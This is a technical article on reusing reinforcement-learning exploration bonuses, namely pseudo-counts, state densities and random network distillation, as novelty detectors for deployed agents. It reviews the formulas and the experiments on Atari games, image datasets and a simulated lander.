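# Exploration bonuses as novelty detectors for deployed agents

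## What an exploration bonus is and what a deployed detector needs

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, the agent, learns a task by acting, observing the results and receiving numerical rewards. An exploration bonus is an extra reward added during training to encourage the agent to seek out situations it has rarely met. To calculate the bonus, the training code computes a number that is high where the agent has little experience and low where it has a lot. A deployed agent could keep using that number as a novelty score, a measure of how unfamiliar the current input is, and raise an alarm when the score gets high. *From Curiosity to Caution* (2026), a paper on language models, describes a reuse of this kind, in which the errors that mark a state as worth exploring can also keep a policy away from inputs far outside its data. Its own results supported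 this reuse, though it acknowledges a debate over how well such scores detect unfamiliar inputs.

### Training with a bonus

In the Atari game *Montezuma's Revenge*, the player guides a character through rooms full of traps, with 24 rooms on the first level. The state is the game's complete situation at one moment, including where the character and its enemies stand, which keys it holds and which doors are open. The agent receives an observation, here the image on the screen, and its policy (a neural network) turns that observation into an action such as a jump. The game then returns a reward, the points won at that step, and moves to the next state. An episode runs from the start of a game to its end. Training adjusts the policy to raise the return, which is the sum of the rewards in an episode, often with later rewards counting for less. *A Survey of Exploration Methods in Reinforcement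 Learning* (Amin, Gomrokchi and colleagues, 2021) points out that the agent gathers its own training data, so an agent that reaches only a small part of its environment has limited knowledge and makes worse decisions.

Rewards in *Montezuma's Revenge* are sparse. Even a perfect player has to take hundreds of steps between rewards, according to Burda, Edwards and colleagues (2018) in *Exploration by Random Network Distillation*. An untrained agent acts more or less at random, and if it never finds a reward, it has nothing to learn from. *Out of Distribution Generalization in Machine Learning* (2021) gives an example in which only one exact sequence of n two-way choices earns a reward. A random agent then needs on the order of 2^n episodes to see its first reward, which is about a million billion episodes for n = 50. Unsurprisingly, most published agents had an average score close to zero on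 *Montezuma's Revenge* when Bellemare, Srinivasan and colleagues (2016) studied the game in *Unifying Count-Based Exploration and Intrinsic Motivation*.

The remedy is to pay the agent for novelty while it looks for points. At each step t it trains on

r_t = e_t + β · i_t

where e_t is the reward from the game, i_t the bonus, and β a positive number that sets how much the bonus counts. When the states are few enough to list in a table, the usual bonus is

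i_t = 1/√N(s_t)

with N(s) the number of earlier visits to state s. The square root comes from statistics. An average over N samples has an error that shrinks as 1/√N, so the bonus is roughly proportional to how wrong the agent's estimates for that state could still be. Some authors have used 1/N instead, which fades faster. Bellemare and colleagues cite a proof by Kolter and Ng that no method with a bonus that small can guarantee near-optimal behaviour, because it explores too little.

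Since 1/√0 is undefined, implementations add a small constant to the count. Bellemare and colleagues added 0.01 and set β to 0.05, which gives a bonus of 0.5 at a count of zero, about 0.05 at a count of one, and 0.005 at a count of 100. *When Do Intrinsic Rewards Lead to Exploration?* (2026) analyses a version with N + 1 under the root. In both versions, the bonus falls steeply at first and then flattens out.

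Raw counts fail in a game played from screen images because exact states hardly ever recur, so N(s) is almost always zero. Practical bonuses therefore replace the count with a quantity that generalizes across similar states. The two most relevant here are the pseudo-count, an effective number of visits derived from a model of state probabilities, and random network distillation (RND), which uses the error of a network trained to copy a fixed random one. Both noticeably improved exploration when they were introduced. The 2016 agent with a pseudo-count bonus learned to get through 15 of the 24 rooms, and the best RND agent of 2018 often found 22.

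Later comparisons were less favorable. Ali Taïga, Fedus and colleagues (2019), in *Benchmarking Bonus-Based Exploration Methods on the Arcade Learning Environment*, tested every bonus with the same learning algorithm for 200 million frames. On five of six hard games, the bonuses did no better than ε-greedy exploration, which takes a random action some fraction of the time. On a second set, made up mostly of easy games, pseudo-counts did worse than ε-greedy everywhere except in *Seaquest*, and RND only matched ε-greedy. More recently, *On Efficient Bayesian Exploration in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2025) warns that a bonus that persists can pull the trained policy away from the best solution, and it scales the bonus by a factor that designers can reduce over time.

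### What a detector has to get right

A bonus only has to rank states well enough that the agent tends to move towards the rarer ones. If it rates a dull corridor too highly, the agent wastes some training frames there, but those visits lower the bonus and the agent usually moves on. The bonus's absolute size hardly matters either. Burda and colleagues found that the scale of their bonus varied greatly between environments and during training, so they divided it by a running estimate of its spread.

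A detector combines a novelty score with a threshold and must answer yes or no at each step or for each episode. Later visits can't correct a wrong answer, which either misses a hazard or takes control away from a policy that was doing fine. Because the threshold is fixed, drift in the scale of the scores can ruin the detector even when it wouldn't affect a learner. Burda and colleagues traced their bonus through one episode of *Montezuma's Revenge* and saw spikes when the character lost a life or narrowly escaped an enemy, but also when it got past an obstacle or picked up an object. The large spike at the end came when it reached a torch for the first time. All of these events are worth revisiting for a learner, but a monitor using the same score would have raised its strongest alarm when the character made progress.

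Deployed agents need some such monitor. *Deployment-Time Reliability of Learned Robot Policies* (2026) treats it as inevitable that robots in uncontrolled settings will meet inputs on which their behaviour becomes unreliable. Inputs that resemble a model's training data are called in-distribution, and those that do not are called out-of-distribution. *Rethinking Out-of-Distribution Detection for Reinforcement Learning* (Nasvytis, Sandbrink and colleagues, 2024) defines the detection task for agents as identifying situations that the agent did not encounter in its training environments. After an alarm, the system can fall back on a prepared response. The paper's example is a self-driving car that parks at the side of the road.

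They also distinguish sensory anomalies, which change what the agent observes but not how the environment works (such as a smudge on a camera), from semantic anomalies, which change how the environment works (such as altered gravity). The distinction matters for exploration bonuses because most are computed from one state at a time. If *Montezuma's Revenge* ran with weaker gravity, each screen might look ordinary and only the sequence would be odd.

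Recent measurements fit that concern. *OOD-RL-Bench* (Mittag, Dazeley and Vamplew, 2026) tested eight detectors on an agent that lands a simulated spacecraft. Several detected corrupted observations with high accuracy, but all eight had difficulty with delayed observations and with faults in how actions take effect. A delayed observation is a familiar one that arrives late, so a score computed from single states is unlikely to rise. None of the eight was RND or a pseudo-count, although one estimated the density of states.

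A good novelty score should also respond only to epistemic uncertainty, which comes from missing experience, and not to aleatoric uncertainty, which more data cannot reduce. In *Uncertainty-Based Out-of-Distribution Classification in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Sedlmeier, Gabor and colleagues (2020) illustrate the difference with the task of predicting how far cars on a highway travel in a given time. If nobody records the speeds, the distances scatter however many cars are measured, so the uncertainty is aleatoric. If the data include speed but every car so far drove equally fast, the uncertainty is epistemic, because more varied data would reduce it. Some bonuses respond to both. According to the analysis in *When Do Intrinsic Rewards Lead to Exploration?*, an agent rewarded for surprise keeps earning reward by leaving a random display switched on, even when it has nothing left to learn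 about the randomness.

A detector's true alarm rate is the share of bad cases it flags, and its false alarm rate is the share of good cases it flags. Papers differ in what they count as bad, which makes their results easy to misread. Nasvytis, Mittag and colleagues count inputs from an altered environment. Xu, Nguyen and colleagues (2025), in *Can We Detect Failures Without Failure Data?*, count episodes in which a robot failed its task. A detector can be good at detecting altered inputs but poor at detecting task failures.

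A detector's detection rate and false alarm rate each mean little alone. Römer, Kobras and colleagues (2025), in *Failure Prediction at Runtime for Generative Robot Policies*, combined an RND score on a robot's observations with a measure of uncertainty in its actions. When either signal could trigger the alarm, the system caught every failure but also flagged 95% of successful episodes. Requiring both signals lowered these rates to 91% and 35%. Timing also matters, since an alarm on the last step of a failed episode is correct but too late to help. A false alarm rate of 1% per step produces about ten false alarms in an ordinary episode of 1,000 steps.

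To compare scores without fixing a threshold, researchers usually report the AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve). It equals the probability that a randomly chosen anomalous input scores higher than a randomly chosen normal one, so 1 is perfect and 0.5 is chance. Suppose four normal inputs score 1, 2, 3 and 4, and two anomalous ones score 3.5 and 5. Seven of the eight possible pairs are in the right order, so the AUROC is 7/8, or 0.875. Multiplying every score by a thousand would not change it. The AUROC therefore measures ranking, which is the part of a detector's job that a bonus already does, but it doesn't show whether a usable threshold exists.

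It can also overstate the performance of a score that changes as an episode goes on. Römer and colleagues saw their scores vary considerably within each episode, often starting at their lowest. If anomalies start late, a score that merely rises with time will look like a good detector. Mittag and colleagues guard against this by comparing anomalous scores only with normal scores from the same time step.

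### The argument for reuse

The case for turning a bonus into a detector rests on four premises:

1. The score is low on the states where the policy was trained.
2. The score is high on states unlike those.
3. Premises 1 and 2 still hold once training has stopped.
4. The states that the score marks are those where the policy is likely to fail.

Premises 1 and 2 have some theoretical support. Sedlmeier and colleagues build on an older result that epistemic uncertainty is approximately inversely proportional to the density of the training data, but in their experiments, whether estimated uncertainty behaved this way depended on the estimator. They trained agents on one configuration of an environment and tested them on increasingly different versions. Uncertainty from an ensemble, meaning the spread between several predictors, rose as the agent's return fell. Uncertainty from dropout, which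 switches off random parts of a single network, did not follow this pattern. In a small grid world, it dropped sharply between two successive changes even though the return also fell. In the spacecraft-landing task, the best ensemble reached an F1 score (a combined measure of precision and recall, with a maximum of 1) of 0.903, while the dropout versions scored between 0.280 and 0.484. RND has since performed reasonably well on robots. In the simulated tasks of Xu and colleagues, it was among the three most accurate of nine scores in 10 of 16 comparisons, and the best in two.

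That result does not bear on premise 3, however, because Xu and colleagues trained their RND networks specifically for detection, on successful demonstrations. A score left over from exploration comes from a network trained on everything the agent did while learning, including thousands of early failures, so it may be low on states that the final policy cannot handle.

Premise 4 can fail in two ways. Römer and colleagues object to pure novelty detectors because they fire on any new situation, including those the policy generalises to. Their test episodes also include failures under entirely normal conditions, where there is no obvious reason for a novelty score to rise.

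A novelty score remains attractive in practice because it needs no examples of failure. Provoking failures can endanger the robot and its surroundings, and no collection of them covers every way a task can go wrong. Xu and colleagues mention one project that had to record about 2,000 robot trajectories, roughly two hours of running, to train a failure classifier. Römer and colleagues used only 50 successful episodes for each simulated task and 10 for each real one. An RND score also takes little compute.

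The other attraction is that an agent trained with an exploration bonus may already have the score when training ends, without extra work. The robots in both 2025 studies learned by imitating demonstrations, without an exploration bonus, so they had no existing score to use. Römer and colleagues list the need to train a separate RND model among the limitations of their method.

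## State densities and pseudo-counts as novelty scores

An agent that explored with a pseudo-count bonus finishes training with a density model, which assigns each state a probability learned from the states the agent visited. Engineers could build two novelty scores from this model. One is the probability itself, with an alarm when it gets too low. The other is the pseudo-count, which depends on how much the probability would rise if the model trained on the state once more. One score can mark a state as novel while the other marks it as familiar, and the two scores fail for different reasons.

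### From a density to a count

Suppose a density model assigns probability ρ to the current state. After it trains on that state once more, the probability is ρ′. Bellemare and colleagues asked which visit counts would produce the same change. They assumed an unknown count N̂ for the state and an unknown total n̂ for all states, and required that one more visit add one to each:

ρ = N̂ / n̂

ρ′ = (N̂ + 1) / (n̂ + 1)

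Replacing N̂ with ρn̂ in the second equation gives n̂ = (1 − ρ′) / (ρ′ − ρ). Multiplying by ρ gives the pseudo-count:

N̂ = ρ(1 − ρ′) / (ρ′ − ρ)

When the density model is a table of visit frequencies, N̂ equals the real visit count. When the model generalizes between similar states, N̂ can be a fraction, and it can be well above zero for a state the agent has never visited.

For example, if ρ = 0.01 and ρ′ = 0.0109, then N̂ is 0.01 × 0.9891 / 0.0009, or about 11, and n̂ is about 1,100. The probability would change by the same amount in a frequency table if the state had appeared 11 times in 1,100 steps. If one more observation raises a state's probability from one in a million to one in 10,000, N̂ is about 0.01, so the state is practically new. If it raises the probability only to 1.01 in a million, N̂ is about 100.

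A state with a density of one in a million can be either new or familiar. If a screen shows one of a million patterns of static at random, each pattern will have appeared about 100 times after 100 million frames, but its probability will still be one in a million. An alarm based on low density would go off at every frame, however much static the agent had seen. A pseudo-count of 100 correctly marks these frames as familiar. In this respect the pseudo-count is closer than the density to a measure of epistemic uncertainty, because it depends on how much the model could still learn.

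The formula gets simpler for images. Even common screens have tiny probabilities, so the factor 1 − ρ′ is practically 1, and what remains depends only on the ratio ρ′/ρ. The logarithm of that ratio, log ρ′ − log ρ, is the prediction gain (PG), and

N̂ ≈ 1 / (e^PG − 1)

In the first example this gives 11.1 instead of 11.0. Bellemare and colleagues also proved that the prediction gain is never smaller than the information gain for density models that average over many simpler models. The information gain measures how far one observation shifts the weights on the simpler models.

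In a comparison of several bonuses based on the same counts, 1/√N̂ led to better play after 200 million frames than the prediction gain did. The choice between them would matter little for a detector, because on images both quantities rank states in practically the same order and so have the same AUROC.

### Two density models for game screens

Computing ρ for an Atari screen requires a model of images. Bellemare and colleagues shrank each frame from 210 × 160 pixels to 42 × 42 and reduced it to eight shades of grey. Their density model, CTS (context tree switching), predicts the shade of each pixel from up to four neighbours (left, above left, above and above right). Each position has its own predictor, which learns from past frames. The probability of a frame is the product of its 1,764 pixel probabilities.

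Such products are very sensitive to small changes in their factors. If every pixel has a probability of 0.99, the frame has a probability of about 2 in 100 million. If seeing the frame once more raises each pixel's probability to 0.9901, the frame becomes about 20% more probable, which corresponds to a pseudo-count of roughly 5.

Bellemare and colleagues tested their pseudo-counts in *Freeway*, a game in which a chicken crosses a busy road. Their scripted policy kept the chicken still for 250,000 frames, moved it up for 250,000 frames and then repeated the cycle. The pseudo-count for reaching the top of the screen was almost zero when the chicken first got across, and on average it grew linearly with real visits. By the end, the chicken had reached the top 1,285 times and had been at its starting position about 140,000 times. Both pseudo-counts were only a fraction of these numbers, and the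 ratio between them did not match the ratio of real visits.

A detector can still work if its scale is wrong, because engineers set its threshold on calibration rollouts, which are episodes recorded under normal conditions. A more worrying result of the *Freeway* test is that the count for the top of the screen also rose slowly while the chicken stood at the bottom, because the two kinds of frame share much of the same picture. A place could therefore seem familiar just because the agent has spent time in one that looks similar.

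CTS learns quickly but is a crude model of images. A year later, in *Count-Based Exploration with Neural Density Models* (2017), Ostrovski, Bellemare and colleagues replaced it with PixelCNN, a neural network that predicts each pixel from the ones before it in reading order. To reduce computation, they used 2 of the network's main building blocks instead of the usual 15 and kept the same small grey frames. An agent with the PixelCNN bonus reached a higher maximum score than one with the CTS bonus in 52 of 57 games.

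Early in training, the network's errors also began to spike at recognizable events. In *Pong*, for example, they jumped at a distinctive green frame that sometimes appears at the start of an episode. That frame is unusual but harmless, so a monitor should ignore it.

### How the count depends on the speed of learning

The derivation of N̂ implicitly assumes that the density model learns at the same rate as a frequency table, in which each new visit matters less than the last. A simple model shows what happens otherwise. At each visit, let the probability of the visited state move a fraction α of the way towards 1, while all other probabilities shrink by the same fraction. Then ρ′ = ρ + α(1 − ρ), and the formula for the pseudo-count becomes

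N̂ = ρ(1 − α) / α

With α = 1/(n + 1), the pseudo-count is ρn, the real count. With α fixed at 0.001, it is 999ρ, so it can't exceed 999 however long the agent trains.

Bellemare and colleagues give an intermediate example in which α shrinks as n^(−2/3). The probabilities still converge to the true frequencies, but after a million steps α is about 1/10,000, and the pseudo-count is only about a hundredth of the real count. More generally, they showed that if a model's probabilities converge to the true frequencies, the ratio of its pseudo-count to the real count tends to 1/ṙ. Here ṙ is the model's rate of change relative to that of a frequency table, so the pseudo-count of a model that learns twice as fast as the table approaches half the real count.

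A neural network cannot simply use the learning-rate schedule of a frequency table. Ostrovski and colleagues compared several schedules and chose a constant learning rate of 0.001, which trained PixelCNN most robustly. To make the counts grow despite the constant rate, they multiplied the prediction gain by 0.1/√n, where n is the number of updates so far. They also found that a training step sometimes overshoots and makes the frame less probable. The prediction gain is then negative, and they set it to zero.

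Both fixes cause problems when the pseudo-count is used as a novelty detector. After a million updates, the multiplier is 0.0001, so a frame that becomes a hundred times more probable after one update on it has a pseudo-count of about 2,200 instead of 0.01. If n stays fixed after training, this changes the scale of the scores but not their order, and calibration can correct for it.

Setting negative gains to zero affects the order of the scores. A gain of zero corresponds to an infinite count, so if the training step on a very strange frame overshoots, the frame gets the most familiar score possible. During exploration, the agent only misses one bonus, but a monitor could miss the anomaly.

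The density model can also learn at a different speed from the policy. Bellemare and colleagues mention that their game-playing network learned much more slowly than CTS. A state can have a large count long before the policy has learned what to do there, so a low novelty score is weaker evidence that the agent will act competently.

### Computing the count after training

During training, the extra look costs little beyond the normal work of fitting the model. Ostrovski and colleagues trained PixelCNN on each frame exactly once, in the order in which the agent saw the frames, so the update that produced ρ′ was also the next real update. On a deployed agent, the update has to be a trial that leaves no trace:

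1. Evaluate the density model on the current frame and store log ρ.
2. Save the model's weights and the running averages that its optimizer keeps.
3. Take one training step on the frame.
4. Evaluate the model again to get log ρ′, and compute N̂.
5. Restore the saved weights and averages.

Without the last step, the model would learn the anomaly. Suppose a camera lens cracks and the first frame it then captures has a count of 0.01. If the model behaves like a frequency table, the count rises to about 1 at the next such frame and about 10 after ten such frames. An alarm with a threshold of 1 would stop almost immediately, even though the lens was still cracked.

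The detector also depends on the learning rate and the optimizer's averages. If a later software version changes either, ρ′ changes too, and engineers have to set the threshold again.

Computation is another obstacle. Ostrovski and colleagues warn that two evaluations and one update at every step can be too slow even in training. For one of their agents, they computed the bonus on only a random 25% of steps. A monitor that did the same would soon detect a cracked lens, but it would miss three out of four anomalies that lasted a single frame. CTS can return the prediction gain with little computation and without an actual update. Networks that estimate 1/n directly need no trial update either.

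### States that share a count

A density model generalizes by giving similar states similar probabilities. *Approximate Exploration through State Abstraction* (Ali Taïga, Courville and Bellemare, 2018) analyzes how this affects pseudo-counts. It divides the states into groups, called abstractions, and compares each state's pseudo-count with the number of visits to its group.

If an exploring agent's count is too low, the bonus lasts too long and the agent needs more samples. If the count is too high, the bonus disappears early and exploration can fail altogether. In a detector, underestimating the count leads to false alarms, and overestimating it leads to missed anomalies.

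Ali Taïga and colleagues found that generalization pushes the count up. Suppose a density model learns how often the agent visits each group but spreads that probability evenly over the G states inside. If a group has had N of n visits, one might expect each of its states to have a pseudo-count of N, or perhaps N/G. The actual value is

N̂ = N × [1 + (G − 1)(N + 1) / (G(n − N))]

which is greater than N whenever the group has more than one state. Take a maze whose rooms contain 100 states each, and an agent that has taken 1,000 steps. If it spent 10 of them in a certain room, every state there has a pseudo-count of 10.1, including the ones it never entered. If it spent 500 steps there, the figure is 996. At 900 steps, it is about 8,900, almost nine times the number of steps the agent has taken in its life.

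The inflation comes from the assumption that one more visit adds one to a single state's count. In this model, a visit raises the counts of all 100 states in the room, so each state's share of the total hardly changes. The formula gives a large pseudo-count when the change is this small.

For a detector, the inflation may not matter much, because it is worst in the regions where the agent spent most of its time, and an accurate group count would also mark those as familiar. The grouping is the greater danger. If a density model gives the same probability to an empty corridor and to one with a small obstacle on the floor, no correction to the count can tell them apart. CTS and PixelCNN both work on shrunken greyscale frames that have already lost fine details.

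Ali Taïga and colleagues offer a corrected count that assumes the total goes up by G with each visit. Since G is unknown, the corrected count requires a second trial update, which would add computation on a deployed agent. They found no significant difference between the two counts in a nine-room grid world and used the original. They also proved that if no group gets more than 1/k of all visits, the inflation is at most a factor of 1 + 2/(k − 1), or about 1.22 for k = 10.

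In the nine rooms, the density model grouped states coarsely, giving every state in a room the same probability. The bonus therefore drew the agent from room to room but gave it no guidance inside them. The agent needed a high rate of random actions to find its way, and in some settings it failed completely.

### The density on its own

The plain density score, −log p(s), avoids most of these problems. It requires one evaluation of the model and no trial update, and it doesn't depend on how fast the model learns. Rejecting low-density inputs goes back at least to a 1994 paper by Bishop. This approach assumes that a model has seen too few examples in low-density regions to make reliable predictions there.

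Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues tested this idea on images in *Do Deep Generative Models Know What They Don't Know?* (2018). They trained Glow, a neural density model, on small photographs of animals and vehicles from CIFAR-10, then evaluated it on photographs of house numbers from SVHN. They reported results in bits per dimension, which is −log₂ p(x) divided by the number of values in the image, so a lower figure means a higher density.

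New CIFAR-10 photographs averaged 3.464 bits per value, and house numbers averaged 2.389, although the model had never trained on house numbers. Each image has 3,072 values, so the difference is about 3,300 bits per image. The model therefore assigned a typical house number about 2^3300 times the density of a typical photograph of the kind it was trained on. An alarm for low density would have missed the house numbers and flagged the ordinary photographs first.

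The same happened with a model trained on pictures of clothing, which gave handwritten digits 1.833 bits and new clothing pictures 2.958. Models trained on faces and on ImageNet, a large and varied collection of photographs, also assigned higher densities to house numbers. A model trained on house numbers, however, did not assign higher densities to CIFAR-10.

Nalisnick and colleagues found the same behaviour in two other kinds of model, including PixelCNN, the type Ostrovski and colleagues had used for exploration. The behaviour was present throughout training, so stopping early would not have helped.

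Glow made it possible to look for a cause because it transforms each image reversibly into a point in a space where a normal distribution describes the data. The density of the image is the density of that point times a volume factor, which measures how much the transformation stretches the space around the image. The house numbers had slightly lower densities as points, as one would hope, but their volume factors were high enough to outweigh this. However, when Nalisnick and colleagues made the volume factor the same for every image, the house numbers still had higher densities. They attributed the gap in this restricted model to the means and variances of the two data sets and to the model's curvature.

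High-dimensional geometry helps explain this result. If each sample consists of 3,072 independent numbers drawn from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, the density is highest where every number is zero, at about e^1536 times the density of a typical sample. But practically no sample falls near that point, because many of the 3,072 numbers are almost certain to lie well away from zero. Samples from a second data set with the same mean and half the spread would also typically have a higher density under the original distribution than the training data, by a factor of about e^1152. Images with little variation can receive high densities for the same reason.

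This could be dangerous for an agent with a camera, because a lens cap produces a uniform dark image, which might have a higher density than any normal view. Models like CTS may be less prone to this error because they have a separate predictor for each position and can learn that part of the screen is always bright. Nalisnick and colleagues worked with image collections and didn't test agents or pseudo-counts, so their results don't show how often the problem would occur in a game or on a robot.

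### Repairs and the choice of coordinates

If foreign images can have densities that are too high, an obvious fix is to flag unusually high densities as well as unusually low ones. *Detecting Out-of-Distribution Inputs to Deep Generative Models Using Typicality* (2019) proposes such a test. It averages the log densities of a group of inputs and checks whether the result is unusually far above or below the average on training data. In the example with 3,072 normal numbers, the test would reject a group of points near zero even though they have the highest densities.

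The test fails when foreign inputs have ordinary densities, as happened with a Glow model trained on faces and tested on CIFAR-10. The average for the CIFAR images was closer to the reference value than the average for new pictures of faces, so no threshold could reject the CIFAR images without also rejecting the new faces. The overlap was smaller with PixelCNN on the same data, which suggests that the result depends on the model as well as the images.

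The published experiments used groups of 2, 10 or 25 inputs, so an agent would have to wait for that many frames. Successive frames are also nearly identical, so 25 of them contain much less evidence than 25 separate photographs.

Two other proposals from 2019 compare the density with a second quantity. Ren and colleagues trained a background model on deliberately corrupted copies of the training data and took the ratio of the two densities, so that features common to all images would cancel out. Serrà and colleagues observed that simple images tend to get high densities, and corrected for this by subtracting an estimate of each image's complexity, based on its file size after standard compression. The first method requires choosing how to corrupt the data and the second requires choosing a compressor, and choices that work for photographs may not suit game screens or robot sensors.

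Le Lan and Dinh raised the more basic objection that the density of a continuous observation depends on the coordinates chosen to represent it, even when the density model has learned the true distribution perfectly.

Suppose a robot measures its distance x to the nearest wall as a fraction of its sensor's range, and the true density is p(x) = 2x between 0 and 1. The density is 0.2 at a distance of 0.1 and 1.8 at 0.9, so the shorter distance looks more unusual. If the robot's software records y = x² instead, the density is 1 everywhere and no distance looks unusual. If it records y = x⁴, the density becomes 1/(2x²), which is 50 at the shorter distance and about 0.6 at the longer one. This reverses the ranking, even though the robot's experience and the recorded information are the same. Low density alone therefore can't show that an observation is anomalous unless someone has chosen coordinates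 in which low density indicates an anomaly.

Discrete states avoid this problem. The shrunken Atari frames are discrete because each pixel has one of eight shades, and relabelling the shades would not change any probability. The designers still have to choose the resolution and the number of shades, and these choices determine which differences the model can detect.

A ratio of two densities stays the same when the coordinates change, because both densities change by the same factor. This is an advantage of using a background model. The prediction gain, the logarithm of ρ′/ρ, also stays the same if the change only re-expresses the same two densities. But a network that receives its inputs in different coordinates would learn differently from the extra observation. Bellemare and colleagues left open whether a pseudo-count computed from continuous densities is the right notion of a count.

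### Density scores on a simulated lander

The image experiments leave open how a density score performs on the observations of an acting agent. Mittag and colleagues provide recent evidence from *LunarLander*, the spacecraft-landing task, where the state consists of only eight numbers: position, velocity, tilt, rate of rotation and the contact of the two legs with the ground. Their density detector uses kernel density estimation. It places a small bump of probability at each state from 30 calibration rollouts and adds them up:

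p̂(x) = (1 / (n hᵈ)) Σ K((x − xᵢ) / h)

K is the shape of the bump, h is its width, d is the number of dimensions, and n is the number of recorded states xᵢ. The novelty score is the negative logarithm of p̂.

The trained policy landed reliably. Mittag and colleagues tested it with nine faults, running 20 episodes for each. Episodes could last up to 500 steps, and the fault began at step 166. They added five of the faults to recorded episodes and introduced the other four while the policy was flying, so that the data included its reactions.

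Kernel density had an average AUROC of 0.730 over all nine faults, which ranked third among eight detectors. A detector based on time-series features averaged 0.839. The best detector, at 0.874, was a dynamics model, which predicts the next state from the current state and action and uses the prediction error as its score. Results varied widely between faults. The table gives the most accurate detector for each fault and its false alarm rate at a threshold that catches 95% of anomalous steps. An uninformative detector would have a false alarm rate of about 95%.

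| Fault | Best detector | AUROC | False alarm rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sensor noise | Time-series features | 0.999 | 0% |
| Missing sensor values | Time-series features | 0.998 | 0% |
| Sensor values shuffled over time | Time-series features | 0.999 | 0% |
| Shifted regime | Kernel density | 0.997 | 0.6% |
| Delayed observations | Dynamics model | 0.697 | 84.6% |
| Stuck actuator | Kernel density | 0.919 | 50.9% |
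| Scaled dynamics | Dynamics model | 0.927 | 17.0% |
| Scaled dynamics for one action only | Dynamics model | 0.636 | 87.6% |
| Gradual drift in dynamics | Dynamics model | 0.869 | 48.7% |

Kernel density did best on the two faults one would expect from how it works. In the shifted regime, all observations move away from their normal values and spread out, so they land where the calibration data are sparse. Kernel density raised its first alarm as soon as the shift began.

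With the stuck actuator, the lander keeps repeating one engine command whatever action the policy selects, and it soon drifts into unusual positions. Mittag and colleagues warn against reading this result as a diagnosis of the actuator, since the detector only responds to the unusual states that follow. Its first alarm came 45 steps after the fault on average. Its scores ranked anomalous steps above normal ones well, but a threshold that caught 95% of anomalous steps would also have flagged half of the normal steps.

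Delayed observations are harder to detect than noise. This test replaces each recorded state with one from up to ten steps earlier, which is still a normal state of the lander, so its density stays high. None of the eight detectors, including kernel density, had an AUROC above 0.697. Time-series features, which had been almost perfect on noise, fell to 0.533, barely above chance.

A pseudo-count should have the same weakness. Bellemare and colleagues define a density model as one that treats states as independent, rather than predicting how one state follows from another. A familiar frame that arrives late would therefore have a high count. Nasvytis and colleagues reported in 2024 that leading detectors for reinforcement learning missed temporal anomalies of this kind. *Fast and Scalable Out-of-Distribution Dynamics Detection* (Aljaafari, Kanade and colleagues, 2025) likewise treats detection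 as a problem about time series rather than single states.

Kernel density's novelty scores also drifted downward, on average, over the course of undisturbed flights, although this varied a lot from flight to flight. The benchmark's same-time comparison removes the effect, but a deployed monitor with one fixed threshold would probably raise more of its false alarms near the start of an episode.

Estimating the density of whole transitions, meaning a state, an action and the next state, might catch delays, because a delayed state may not fit the action before it. For the lander, this would increase the number of dimensions from 8 to 17, and kernel density estimates get worse as dimensions are added because the same recorded data have to cover a much larger space. A camera image has thousands of dimensions. The benchmark's results come from one simple environment and one policy, so they don't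 show how well any of the eight detectors would work on images.

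## Random network distillation and what its error measures

After training, random network distillation (RND) computes its score with one pass through two networks and changes neither. Computing a pseudo-count requires a trial update to the density model, whose weights must then be carefully restored. Burda and colleagues wanted a bonus that took little enough computation to use with many copies of a game at once, which they considered difficult with pseudo-counts. They ran most of their experiments on 128 copies in parallel.

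### How the score works

Both networks turn an observation into a list of k numbers, called an embedding. The target network gets random weights at the start and never changes. The predictor network also starts with random weights, but it trains to reproduce the target's output on the observations that the agent collects. The novelty score of an observation x is the squared error

score(x) = ‖f̂(x) − f(x)‖²

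where f(x) is the target's embedding and f̂(x) the predictor's. To compute it, subtract one list from the other, square the differences and add them up. Suppose k = 3, and on a familiar frame the target's output is (0.4, −1.1, 0.7) and the predictor's is (0.3, −0.9, 0.7). The score is 0.01 + 0.04 + 0, or 0.05. If the outputs on a strange frame are (−0.6, 0.2, 1.5) and (0.1, 0.1, 0.6), the score is 1.31.

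The target's outputs only give the predictor a function of the observation to learn and have no meaning of their own. Other fixed functions, such as a sinusoidal function of the input, can serve the same purpose.

In the Atari experiments, training went as follows:

1. A random agent plays for a small number of steps, and the training code records the mean m and standard deviation s of each pixel.
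2. The learning agent plays 128 steps in each copy of the game. The code computes the score of every new frame and uses it as the bonus.
3. The code updates m and s with the new frames.
4. Gradient descent, which changes weights in small steps that reduce an error, adjusts the predictor to match the target on these frames. The policy trains on the same batch.
5. The cycle repeats from step 2.

With 128 copies running, the predictor trained on only a random quarter of the frames. Otherwise it would have learned faster than in earlier experiments with 32 copies, and the bonus would have faded sooner.

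The two networks receive a single greyscale frame of 84 × 84 pixels, while the policy receives the last four frames. Like other scores computed from single states, the RND score therefore contains no information about movement.

Before a frame enters either network, the code normalizes each pixel value x to

(x − m) / s, clipped to lie between −5 and 5

Burda and colleagues call normalizing the observations crucial because the target network's weights are frozen and can't adapt to the scale of the data. Without normalization, the target's output may hardly vary from one observation to the next and so contain little information about them.

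Clipping is harmless for exploration but affects what a detector can register. Suppose a robot's distance sensor read 2 metres on average during training, with a standard deviation of 0.5. Readings of 4.5 metres and 100 metres both become 5 after normalization and clipping, so they have the same effect on the score. In contrast, a pixel that was almost always black has a tiny standard deviation, so even a faint change can reach the limit of 5. The detector might then detect a new object in a corner that was always dark, but it might also raise an alarm over a slight change in lighting.

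### The test on handwritten digits

To check that the error tracks experience, Burda and colleagues ran a small experiment on MNIST, a collection of handwritten digit images. They trained predictors on mixtures of zeros and one other digit, varying the proportions but keeping the total number of images the same. The zeros stood for states an agent has seen many times, and the other digit for states it has rarely visited. The error on new images of the rarer digit fell as the number of training examples of that digit increased.

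The digit test supports using RND as a bonus, because each curve follows one kind of image and shows its error falling with experience. A detector, however, has to compare the error on a strange input with the errors on familiar inputs of other kinds, and some images may be easier to predict than others regardless of experience. An unfamiliar image that is easy enough to predict can have a lower error than a familiar but complicated one. The test doesn't rule this out, because it varied the amount of data but not the kind of image.

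### Four sources of error

A trained predictor can be wrong for several reasons, and Burda and colleagues list four:

- The training data contained few similar examples.
- The correct answer is partly random.
- The predictor lacks necessary information, or it is too limited to represent the correct answer.
- The training process failed to find the best predictor available.

Of the four sources of error, only the lack of similar examples is epistemic uncertainty, and a detector should respond only to that source. The other three can cause false alarms by raising the error on familiar inputs.

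In RND, the target is a fixed function, so the correct embedding for a given observation never varies. RND also avoids the problem of a limited predictor, provided the designers choose one that can represent the target. The predictor's size relative to the target affects how well the score separates familiar inputs from unfamiliar ones.

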